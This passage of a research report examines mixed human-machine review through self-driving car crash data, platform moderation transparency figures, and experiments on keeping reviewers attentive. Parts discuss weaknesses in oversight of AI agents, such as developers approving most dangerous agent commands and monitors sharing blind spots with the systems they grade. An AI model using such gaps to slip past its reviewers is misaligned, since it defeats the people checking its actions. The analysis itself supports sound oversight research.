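Uber had designed the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take control. If a crash was unavoidable after the delay, the system would not brake hard to reduce the impact. By the time the system detected the emergency, it was too late for a person to prevent the crash by braking. An operator could therefore help only by noticing the danger earlier.

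The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including one glance of 26.5 seconds. But the agency also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely reviewed the in-car video of its operators. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the radars might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that a standard version of the car might have avoided the pedestrian or hit her more slowly.

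In this crash, the mixed arrangement probably did worse than an attentive driver without automation and perhaps worse than the factory braking system. Uber's software and its operator each relied on the other to handle the emergency. A single crash can't show how often this happens, and a driver in an ordinary car might have been looking at a phone too.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs its cars without a driver watching, although its staff can help a car remotely. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. They read each of the company's crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, at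 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers.

The injury result looks robust, because Waymo's rate would still be only about 0.42 if all seven of its crashes of unknown severity had caused injuries. But nearly half of the Waymo cars in the sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The choice of which crashes to keep was subjective, and no other company published the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

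Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers would average only about one fatal crash over that distance, so the absence of deaths is almost no evidence about whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company counts this as 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026. The percentage is close to the institute's, which is reassuring because Teoh and colleagues chose their crashes independently, but both analyses depend on Waymo's count of its own miles.

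Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that hurts no one. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an imminent hazard. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in every city. The company says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not add to its injury figures. The institute's study excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

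There are driving figures for people, for supervised machines and for machines that drive alone, but they don't come from a single comparison. The institute compared supervised cars with similar models, and Waymo's taxis with all human drivers in a few cities, so the 62% and the 68% can't be compared directly. Driverless taxis look much safer than the average driver on city streets, while the benefit of partial automation that a driver must supervise remains unproven. This pattern is consistent with outcomes being worst under partial automation, but doesn't establish that they are.

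### Watching, time and handover

Mixed review works better in the recent screening studies than in supervised cars. One likely reason is that a radiologist examines each scan, with or without the AI's help, while a driver using partial automation has nothing to do but watch until something goes wrong. IIHS warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising the car can wear down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

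Emergency braking reverses the roles, with the person driving and the machine monitoring and intervening. This also combines person and machine, and it works well. IIHS credits it with halving rear-end crashes. The comparison with partial automation is useful because the same car and driver can have both features. A machine can watch for a rare event continuously, whereas a driver supervising partial automation has to do the part of the work that people do worst.

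Radiologists also have more time than people supervising automated cars. They can look at a mammogram again if their minds wander, and they can leave a doubtful one for a meeting. In Tempe, even an attentive operator would have had only two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react.

The handover is also easier in screening, because each scan is a separate case and the second reader can examine the whole image from the beginning. A driver has to take over a moving car in the middle of an event, without knowing what the car has detected or is about to do. Waymo largely avoids this problem by requiring the car to handle emergencies itself. However, it has gone back to putting specialists behind the wheel for its freeway tests, so for now their attention matters again.

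These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by changing one feature at a time across both fields. Radiologists are also specialists, while almost anyone can buy a supervised car. The older computer marks brought little benefit even though radiologists had time to look and examined every scan themselves, so those conditions don't guarantee a good result.

A developer approving an AI agent's commands can take time over each one, like someone reading a mammogram, but mostly watches a machine do harmless things, like a supervising driver. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though nothing rushed them. More time is unlikely to help people much if they have already stopped looking.

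## What content moderation records show

Social media platforms split review between automated monitors and people on a far larger scale than hospitals or carmakers do. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish a transparency report twice a year and send a short record of each moderation decision to a public database. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million of these records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025.

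Despite the scale of the data, many of the published figures don't show whether mixed review does worse than people or software alone, because they measure how often users complain and win rather than how often reviewers are wrong.

### The path of a post

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of automated monitor. The first limits how fast an account can act, to stop bots. The second looks for copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. The third is an AI model that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. The model can leave the post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or escalate it to a human reviewer. Reviewers also receive posts that users have reported. Software orders their queue by how severe the problem looks, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.

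If Facebook removes a post, the author can ask for another review. Someone who reported a post that Facebook left up can do the same. Users in the EU who lose this review can go to an independent dispute body.

A mistake can happen at any of these stages, but most leave a public trace only if somebody complains.

| Failure | What leaves a trace |
|---|---|
| The monitor passes a bad post | A user reports it and Facebook then removes it |
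| The monitor removes a harmless post | The author complains and wins |
| A reviewer leaves up a bad post | The person who reported it complains and wins |
| A reviewer removes a harmless post | The author complains and wins |
| The second review repeats the mistake | The user goes to an outside body and wins |

Content moderation records are better at revealing wrongful removals than bad posts that were missed, because people usually notice when their own post disappears, while a bad post that stays up may go unnoticed.

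YouTube also estimates its misses by having reviewers judge a sample of video views from around the world, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). Videos that broke the rules accounted for 0.10–0.12% of views in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.14–0.15% in the second. These figures cover what gets past software and people together, so they can't be used to tell which of the two missed a video.

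### What the platforms report

Starting with the second half of 2025, platforms must report the precision and recall of their automated tools. Precision is the share of a tool's removals that are correct, and recall is its catch rate. Platforms do not have to publish the same figures for human reviewers.

The table's removal and complaint figures for Facebook come from Meta and cover the first half of 2025. The rest of the table covers the second half. TikTok's removal figures come from Social Media Today. The complaint figures for TikTok and YouTube come from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, in which Maynard calculated them from official files. The other figures are from Trujillo and colleagues.

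| | Facebook | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 23.8 million posts removed | 112 million items removed | 30.0 million actions, excluding ads |
| Share made automatically | 81% | 94% | – |
| Stated precision of automated tools | 96% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Stated recall of automated tools | 52% | 94% | 0.15% |
| Complaints | 2.25 million | 15.4 million | 7.0 million |
| Share of complaints that led to a reversal | 35% | 46% | 10% |

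For TikTok and YouTube, the complaints cover more kinds of decisions than the first row does, so dividing one by the other would be misleading.

Of the three platforms, YouTube has the lowest reversal rate and the lowest stated precision for its tools. If reversal rates tracked errors, YouTube's should have been the highest.

The recall figures don't all seem to measure the same thing. TikTok's is 93.8%, the same as the share of its removals that software made without a person. If TikTok calculated recall that way, it left out posts that broke the rules but were never found, which recall is supposed to count. YouTube's figure would mean that its tools miss more than 99% of the posts that break its rules, which is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that automated systems are the first to detect the vast majority of the content YouTube acts on.

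Platforms must also report overall accuracy, which is even less informative. Facebook and Instagram both report 100% after rounding, although by Facebook's own count its tools catch only about half of the bad posts. Since nearly all posts are harmless, a tool that removed nothing would also score close to 100%.

In the first half of 2025, users of Google's shopping service appealed against fewer than 0.07% of its automated actions, and Google overturned 71% of the appealed actions it had finished reviewing. Google could therefore accurately report an overturn rate of 71% or of less than 0.05%, depending on whether it counted only reviewed appeals or all automated actions. Neither figure is an error rate, because nobody checked the actions that users didn't appeal.

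For Google Maps, people instead checked a random sample of everything users had contributed, including items the software left alone. This method counts misses as well as wrongful removals, and doesn't depend on who complains. The reviewers judged the automated decision correct 88% of the time (95% interval 81% to 92%), with rates ranging from 72% for Maltese to 94% for Greek and Norwegian.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

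In February 2026 the European Commission announced that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users had appealed internally since the DSA took effect. This rate covers only appealed decisions, so it doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, and an arrangement with fewer reversals doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes.

Suppose two moderation systems each handle a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. Software removes posts on its own in the first system, while a person must confirm each removal in the second. Authors whose harmless posts are removed appeal 40% of the time in the first system but only 20% of the time in the second, perhaps because they know a person has already looked. Authors whose posts did break the rules appeal 4% of the time in both. The platform reverses every wrongful removal that an author appeals, and no other removals.

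| | Software alone | Person confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 6,500 |
| Harmless posts among them | 1,000 | 650 |
| Appeals over harmless posts | 400 | 130 |
| Appeals over bad posts | 360 | 234 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 53% | 36% |
| Bad posts left up | 1,000 | 4,150 |

One removal in ten is wrong under both arrangements. The arrangement with human confirmation has a much lower reversal rate only because fewer people appeal when their posts are wrongly removed. It also leaves four times as many bad posts up, which does not affect the reversal rate.

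Reversals can still set a minimum for the number of mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written by three Meta employees, shows that this minimum holds however few users appeal. Suppose a platform has promised that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. If it reverses 47,000 out of a million removals, it has broken the promise, unless more than 36% of those reversals were goodwill gestures or otherwise did not correct mistakes.

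Reversals can be used to check a platform's stated accuracy rate only if both cover the same decisions. TikTok removed about 21.2 million items in the EU in the second half of 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025) reports that the platform reinstated almost 1.5 million items after users objected, about 7% of that total. Yet TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.12% for the same period. The most likely explanation is that the figures describe different sets of decisions, in which case readers can't use one to check the other.

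The promised error rate also has to be based on something other than appeals. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report* (2023) treats the outcomes of user appeals as the relevant measure of its automated tools. For the first half of 2025, Meta used the share of automated actions that it later undid, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. A platform can look more accurate on measures like these by granting fewer appeals. Meta acknowledges that not every post it restores was removed by mistake, and that it doesn't restore every post that was.

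Meta's rate also varied widely by language. For ordinary Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, so all 24 languages were above the overall rate of 4.1%. The overall rate presumably includes many decisions that don't belong to any of these languages.

Evidence about bad posts that stay up is scarcer. In the first half of 2025, people who had reported ordinary Facebook posts made 1.94 million complaints about the outcome. Facebook then removed 190,252 posts, about 10% of the number of complaints. Some users take such disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that describes its remit in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Courthouse News reports that the centre reviewed more than 1,400 refusals to remove reported hate speech in the year to March 2026 and overturned 70% of them. The share was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58%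 for YouTube.

The outside body's 61% covers only hate speech cases that someone cared about enough to pursue, so the gap between it and Facebook's 10% doesn't show how lenient Facebook is towards itself. Neither figure measures the share of all bad posts that Facebook misses.

### Automation and reversals on Facebook

Facebook automates the enforcement of some rules much more than others, which allows a rough test of whether reversals peak at intermediate levels of automation. The table groups 14 of its rules by the share of removals that software made in the first half of 2025.

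| Automated share of removals | Complaints per 100 removals | Posts restored per 100 complaints | Posts restored per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–15% (bullying, incitement to violence) | 21 | 17 | 3.6 |
| 44–78% (nine rules, including hate speech and fraud) | 15 | 36 | 5.5 |
| 91–99% (spam, nudity, cybersecurity) | 5 | 44 | 2.4 |
| The same without spam | 10 | 59 | 5.8 |

These figures could support the claim that oversight is weakest under partial automation or that it is weakest under full automation, depending on the column and on whether spam is included. The last column shows that Facebook restored the largest share of removals in the middle group. But spam makes up 71% of removals in the most automated group, and without spam that group's rate is slightly higher than the middle group's. Restorations per complaint rise with automation.

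Differences between the rules could explain any of these patterns. Judging whether a joke is bullying is unlike recognising a spam link, and people who lose a post to a bullying rule complain four times as often as those in the most automated group. Some complaints also concern removals from earlier periods. In the middle group, software alone may have removed half of the hateful posts and human moderators the other half, with few posts handled by both, so the review of each post was not necessarily partly automated.

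Facebook's handling of notices that a post is illegal comes closer to review by people alone. People review every notice, though software applies their decisions to duplicates. Users made 10,141 complaints about having their posts restricted on legal grounds, and Facebook restored 4,133 posts, or 41%. That is higher than the 35% for posts removed under Facebook's own rules, where most removals were automatic. However, defamation is harder to judge than spam, so the comparison gives little reason to think that people make more mistakes than software.

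### When YouTube sent its moderators home

Studying changes in how one platform reviews posts can avoid some of these problems, because the company and most of its rules stay the same. In early 2020, YouTube began relying more on software so that its reviewers could stay at home during the pandemic. The second quarter of 2020 was the first full quarter under this system, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020).

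With fewer reviewers, YouTube had to accept either more wrongful removals or more bad videos staying up. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that YouTube chose more wrongful removals. The table uses figures from Axios, TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

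| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About half as many | 11.4 million |
| Removals for violent extremism | 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so the share of removals that users appealed stayed at about 3% per quarter. However, the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. Together, these figures are better evidence of a rise in the share of wrong removals than a single reversal rate would be. They aren't conclusive, because the staff who judged appeals may have become more lenient or the mix of people appealing may have changed.

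The figures fit the formal models' prediction that dropping human confirmation raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. YouTube removed over five million more videos than in the previous quarter and reinstated 120,000 more, so at least some of the additional removals were mistakes. If most of the others were correct, the change caught millions of rule-breaking videos that would otherwise have stayed up, at least for a while.

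But besides taking people out of the process, YouTube applied stricter automatic rules on extremism and child safety, according to MyJoyOnline. Lockdowns may also have changed what people uploaded. The figures show that YouTube accepted more wrongful removals in order to remove more videos overall. They don't show whether its usual mix of software and reviewers was weaker than either alone, partly because they leave out bad videos that stayed up.

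### Fewer moderators, new systems

TikTok cut its human moderation staff for the EU by 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). In that half-year, software made 94.1% of TikTok's 104 million removals without human review, only slightly more than the 93.8% in the previous half-year.

TikTok's stated accuracy fell from 99.2% in the first half of 2025 to 91.8%, the figure Trujillo and colleagues list, in the second. The number of removals it reported also rose from 27.8 million to about 112 million as the EU introduced a common reporting template. TikTok probably changed what it counted, so the two accuracy figures may not be comparable, and the staff cuts may not explain the drop.

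YouTube's complaint figures changed even more abruptly. In the first half of 2025, it reported 489,532 complaints, excluding those about ads. When it either upheld or reversed the original decision, it reversed it 56% of the time. Most of the reversals concerned limits on earning money from videos. For the second half, Maynard counts 7.0 million complaints, with a reversal rate of 9.6%. It is more plausible that YouTube changed what it counts as a complaint than that its decisions improved so suddenly.

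Meta changed its rules and its software at about the same time. In January 2025 it announced steps to allow more speech, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) credits more targeted automation with reducing mistakes. But a platform that prohibits less may also remove fewer harmless posts, whether people or software review them. By March 2026 Meta had begun using more advanced AI to enforce its rules, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

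Meta said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in late 2025. That rate is a share of everything people posted rather than of everything Meta removed, so with 200 billion posts in a quarter, a rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 200 million wrongful removals. During that quarter, a bug also briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Human reviewers make mistakes too, but a single software fault can affect a very large number of decisions at once.

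Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how much bad content remains on its platforms. If the measured amount changes after the new enforcement systems are introduced, outsiders may not know whether enforcement or the measurement has changed. Content could also go uncounted if the enforcement and measurement systems both tend to miss it, the same risk as with the model that graded Claude Code sessions. Changes in human labelling can also have a large effect on the estimates. The estimated share of nudity and sexual content on Instagram rose by about half in late 2025, which Meta attributes to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work.

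### What the EU database can't compare

Unlike the transparency reports, the DSA database labels each decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. Researchers could compare error rates across the three groups if the labels were reliable and the records showed which decisions were wrong.

Platforms do not reliably label how automated their moderation decisions are. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, although Meta reports extensive automated moderation. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partially automated in the database but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual and reported making them on the same day the posts appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

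The records also describe each decision without including the post, so outsiders can't judge whether the decision was right or find similar posts that went through a different kind of review. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025), an earlier study of 439 million records, found that automated decisions were faster and more often applied across the whole EU. The database allows comparisons like these, but it can't show whether mixed moderation is less accurate than people alone, software alone or the better of the two.

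Platforms hold some of the data needed to compare software and people working separately. Before Meta launches a new tool, it records what the tool would have done without letting it act, and human reviewers assess those decisions. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by software and people. Publishing these results for the same kinds of post would give outsiders a first comparison.

To measure the effect of combining software and human review, a platform would have to assign posts at random. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals once sent a random 5–10% of its draft decisions for an extra quality check, as Agarwal and colleagues at Meta recount. Researchers found that the check had no appreciable effect on how often the cases later came back from appeal. Those checks involved only people, but the method would work for content moderation. A platform could randomly assign similar posts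 to software, people or both, and have a separate panel judge the decisions without knowing who had made them. The panel would also need to see posts that stayed up, because complaints are least likely to reveal posts that were wrongly left up.

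## Studies that try to keep human reviewers attentive

A platform that randomly assigned posts to software, people or both could learn which arrangement does worst, but not why. Experiments that change only the reviewers' pay, instructions or mix of cases are more useful for finding the cause. If such a change restores the reviewers' performance, sharing the work with a machine isn't enough by itself to cause the weakness. If it doesn't, the weakness may be built into the arrangement, or the change may have been a poor remedy.

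### Planted threats at airports

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag and then notifies the screener that the weapon was fake. This gives screeners more threats to find and regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. Airports also use the fake threats to measure each screener's catch rate, and many require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test.

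Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of planted threat images. It is harder to tell whether planted images help screeners find real weapons. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites a comparison in which detection improved at airports that had adopted the system, relative to those that had not. However, the airports may have differed in other ways, and the authorities keep most of the performance data secret.

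The same paper describes four laboratory experiments on planting extra targets. In the last one, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in a tenth of the 150 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials that always contained a planted target raised the catch rate on the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%, while false alarms stayed below 2%. Most of the gain was for the letter that the researchers planted more often, whose catch rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, there was no benefit for a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking suggested a reason for this pattern. Students looked first at items that resembled the usual planted letter, but they didn't inspect more of each display.

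This could be a serious limitation in the review of AI agents. Planting file deletions may make a firm's reviewers better at spotting file deletions but no better at spotting a leaked access token. Planted cases also made up a quarter of all trials in the last experiment, far more than most firms would accept.

The students in these experiments had no automated help, so partial automation can't explain why they missed so many letters. But an automated monitor can create the same problem by removing most of the bad cases before a person looks.

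Plants can also make people flag too much. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared plants with double reading in a laboratory imitation of breast screening. Either two volunteers searched every image, or one volunteer searched each image and the effort saved went into searching extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With plants, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from images without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The result is more encouraging for plants than that advice suggests, because one reader with plants did about as well as two without. But only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so the comparison is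 rough.

### Paying people to catch planted errors

Planted errors may also help with paying reviewers to stay attentive, since a bonus for accurate output has to grow at least in proportion to 1/*p* as the AI's error rate *p* falls. Yin and colleagues propose making the AI deliberately wrong on a random share ρ of tasks, called sentinels, and paying reviewers a bonus *b* for each sentinel they correct.

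Let *q*(*e*) be the chance that effort *e* exposes an error, *c*(*e*) the burden of that effort, and μ(*b*) the value of the bonus to the reviewer. The reviewer increases effort until the expected gain from a little more equals the extra burden:

ρ × μ(*b*) × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

The primes denote rates of change. If *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, then *q*′(*e*) = 1 and *c*′(*e*) = *e*, so the reviewer chooses effort *e* = ρμ(*b*). The AI's ordinary error rate does not appear in this formula, so effort does not change as the AI improves.

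Suppose a dollar of bonus is worth a dollar to the reviewer, so that μ(*b*) = *b*. If 5% of tasks are sentinels, which contain planted errors, and each sentinel corrected earns $16, effort is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, and the reviewer catches 80% of both the planted errors and the AI's own. Over 1,000 tasks, the reviewer corrects 40 of the 50 sentinels and earns $640, or 64 cents per task. Getting the same effort with a bonus for correct output would cost about $80 per task when the AI errs 1% of the time.

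Each real error still costs more to catch as the AI improves. At a 1% error rate, the 950 ordinary tasks contain about 9.5 errors, and the reviewer catches 7.6 of them for about $84 each. At a 0.1% error rate, each error caught costs about $840. The scheme keeps reviewers working at a fixed cost per task, but an employer might reasonably decide that catching the errors is no longer worth the money.

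Reviewers may also learn to spot the sentinels and relax on everything else. In the example, if they think an ordinary task has a 4% chance of being a sentinel instead of 5%, their effort on it falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If they can always tell the two apart, their effort on ordinary tasks falls to zero. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real past mistakes, which should look like any other output, or altering its output in ways that resemble its natural errors. In their simulations, the scheme still beat the alternatives when reviewers' suspicion of ordinary tasks was a fifth too low. But the simulated reviewers behaved as the model predicts, and Yin and colleagues did not test the scheme on people.

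Airports have found it hard to make planted threats convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. The screeners judged that 34% had either a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag. The screeners knew that every image contained a planted threat, so their ratings don't show how often people recognise one on the job. Reusing real mistakes would avoid such flaws but requires a supply of them, and Anthropic's March 2026 test set held only 52 real dangerous actions.

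If reviewers can only approve or reject, someone who rejected everything would catch all 50 sentinels and collect $800 without reading anything. The model rules this out by assuming that reviewers change the AI's output only when they have found an error. In practice, the employer would also have to penalise false alarms.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can try to make people think before they accept an AI's advice, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these designs on 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. One design made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and then let them revise. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.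 The researchers compared these with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

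Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy they lost when they saw a wrong suggestion. In all the designs with AI, people did better than alone but fell short of the AI's own 75% accuracy.

Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing also led people to reject some good suggestions. Based on the averages in the table, accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy when the AI was wrong in fewer than about one in five cases. Forcing could still be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

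Forcing can also be slow. A 30-second wait on each of the 5,085 flags in the earlier monitor example would add about 42 hours. Users may dislike it too, though the evidence is mixed. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) repeats the finding that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in trust and liking could be due to chance. The clearer result was a correlation, in which participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its AI was wrong.

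The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first is better than waiting. Later work has not settled which design is best. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants looked for errors in plans and drafts written by an AI. They were more accurate with one design, "Assumptions", but this advantage was not uniform once the researchers accounted for differences between participants. Most differences in over-reliance between the designs were not significant.

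Paying for accuracy may encourage people to use their own judgement. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost stopped people from saying they didn't know an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy led them to seek advice less and answer more accurately, but only partly restored their willingness to admit uncertainty. But in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, a bonus did not stop workers from relying too much on the AI's reasoning. That AI was usually right, which may have made workers less likely to suspect mistakes.

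A firm can go further and never show the first reviewer the AI's verdict, as in the tiebreaker arrangement that Berger and colleagues simulated, but this needs more staff.

### Rare cases, prompts and shifts

Caruso and colleagues found that people are much more reluctant to report targets when they are rare (*g* = −1.80 across 62 comparisons from 29 publications). The shift was smaller in the larger, more precise studies, so the average probably overstates the effect.

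Feedback on every case tends to increase this reluctance, but feedback only on planted cases is more promising because it reminds reviewers that there is something to find.

Short bursts of bad cases can have a similar effect. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which people searched 1,000 X-rays of luggage, 2% of which showed a threat. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images, half of which showed a threat, and gave people feedback during these blocks. People's miss rate on the 1,000 images fell to the same level as in the blocks, but they raised more false alarms. In later studies, professional cytologists and baggage screeners also became better at telling bad cases from harmless ones. The benefit fades within a few dozen cases, so a firm would have to keep repeating the bursts.

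*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards can also reduce misses of rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that telling people they had missed a target when there was none can reduce misses too, but few employers could keep up this deception for long.

Other plausible remedies have failed. In *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, researchers told people where they had or had not looked and found essentially no benefit across six experiments. One experiment showed a gain, but a near-exact repeat did not. Forcing people to wait before they answer has not eliminated the low-prevalence effect either.

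Having a monitor approve an AI agent's harmless actions makes bad cases less rare among the actions left for people to review. It also cuts the number of prompts and might reduce approval fatigue. In Yan's experiment, which came close to testing this, screening by a model raised the share of overreach among the actions people judged from 39% to 70%, yet they blocked no more of it. The session was short, so reviewers may have had little fatigue to relieve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction at important decisions, rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, but do not test these measures.

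The evidence supports shorter shifts mainly when the workload is high. European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes at a time. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time while 19 others kept to the usual limit. Over four months, the first group's catch rate on planted threats stayed stable during sessions with a low or average workload but fell when the workload was high. An earlier airport study that the paper cites found the same pattern. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Screeners in the newer study could stop early if they felt tired, which may have hidden some of the decline.

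Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The rate at which they detected cancer held steady over 200 cases read without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. They also became faster, and the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The data came from a randomised trial that changed the order of cases to counter fatigue, but the change had no effect.

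The experts in England set their own pace and took breaks when they liked, while airport screeners have a queue to clear. Limiting how fast people review therefore looks more useful than limiting how long they review, although neither study assigned workloads at random.

### Which remedies have the most support

The table ranks the main remedies by the strength of the evidence that they help.

| Remedy | Evidence | Where it fits best |
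|---|---|---|
| Planted cases that resemble real ones | Several experiments, some with professionals, though false alarms sometimes rise | Supervision of agents through approval prompts |
| Deciding or waiting before seeing the AI's answer | A randomised experiment found less over-reliance but no gain in overall accuracy; later results are mixed | Advice |
| A slower pace of work | Field studies that did not randomise workload | Routing, where escalated cases form a queue |
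| Bonuses for catching planted AI errors | Theory and simulations | Advice, with reviewers paid by the task |
| Fewer prompts through automatic screening | One small experiment with no gain | Routing of an agent's actions |

Planted tests are practical only where missing one does no harm. Airports can screen a bag again, and Anthropic changed only the text of a permission prompt. Drivers supervising a car are much harder to keep attentive, because nobody can safely put a pedestrian on the road as a test or give the driver longer to decide.
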